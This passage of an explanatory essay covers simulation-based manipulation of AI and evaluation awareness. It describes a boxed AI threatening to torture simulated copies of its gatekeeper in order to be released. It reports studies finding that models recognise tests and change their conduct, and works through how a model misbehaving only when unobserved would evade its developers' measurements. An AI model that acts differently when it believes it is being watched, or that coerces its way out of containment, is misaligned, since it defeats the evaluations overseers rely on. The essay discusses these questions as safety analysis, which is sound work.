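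One of them proposed an answer that uses Matolcsi's method in reverse. Dave can decide now that if humanity ever builds a friendly superintelligence, he will ask it to simulate this moment many more times than the boxed AI could, and to reward every copy who refuses. If the friendly superintelligence runs three billion copies and the boxed AI runs three million, a copy who refuses is a thousand times more likely to be rewarded than tortured. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You're a Simulation* describes a version with a trillion copies and endless bliss for those who open the box, and suggests that the only defence may be a firm policy of ignoring certain kinds of blackmail.

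The puzzle shows that if people act on beliefs they get by counting copies, whoever has the most computers can manipulate them. It doesn't refute the indifference principle, which concerns what Dave should believe, not what he should do. An AI might likewise conclude that we could manipulate it this way. Anyone who thinks Dave should refuse has some reason to expect an AI to ignore Matolcsi's simulators too. Matolcsi would answer that he is making an offer, not a threat, because the simulated AI ends up no worse off than if nobody had created it. Soares replied that an AI that cared about its copies' experiences might still count it as a threat.

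### Recognising a test

Existing AI systems face the more ordinary question of whether a particular situation is real. When a developer gives an AI agent invented emails from an invented company, the agent may suspect that the company doesn't exist without doubting that the rest of the world does. This is called evaluation awareness. The evidence for it comes from the situation itself, such as a plot that is too neat or a company with no history. An agent could be very good at noticing such evidence and have no opinion about the simulation hypothesis.

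In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, had risen from 2 per cent to 20.6 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares cite OpenAI's system card (safety report) for GPT-5, in which METR found that the model sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach to suit the kind of test.

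This supports their case against nested simulations, since developers who can't disguise a short test probably can't disguise a whole environment. They present it as a sign that a cleverer AI would see through any false world, but it isn't evidence that an AI could detect simulators far more capable than itself.

More immediately, a model's ability to recognise tests can make their results misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of the situations it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 20.6 per cent of tests, its developers will measure a rate of 7.9 per cent, which is fairly close to 10. If it recognises 95 per cent, they will measure 0.5 per cent, and may release a model that misbehaves 20 times as often as it did in testing.

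A model can also mistake the real world for a test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that it suspects a test in 20.6 per cent of tests and 5 per cent of real tasks, and that one task in a thousand is a test. Out of a million tasks, it would suspect a test correctly about 200 times and wrongly about 50,000 times, so more than 99 per cent of its suspicions would be wrong. The model may have no way of knowing this, because it learned its habits in training, where many of the tasks were artificial.

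This mistake matters most when a test rewards conduct that would be harmful elsewhere. To measure how well an AI can break into computers, a developer sets up mock targets and gives the AI credit for getting in. In the terms of the table above, that developer is a simulator who rewards the opposite of restraint. An agent that mistakes a real company's network for one of these targets could do serious damage without intending to.

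Anthropic capture relies on an AI being more careful when it doubts that its world is real. Hanson, writing for people, drew nearly the opposite lesson, that anyone who might be simulated should care less about distant strangers. An AI that wants to avoid harm needs a rule that works when it is unsure. Suppose it is 99 per cent confident that a task is an exercise. A destructive step would earn one point in an exercise but do 1,000 points' worth of damage if the target were real. On average, the step would gain 0.99 points and lose 10, so the AI should not take it unless it is more than 99.9 per cent sure that the task is an exercise.
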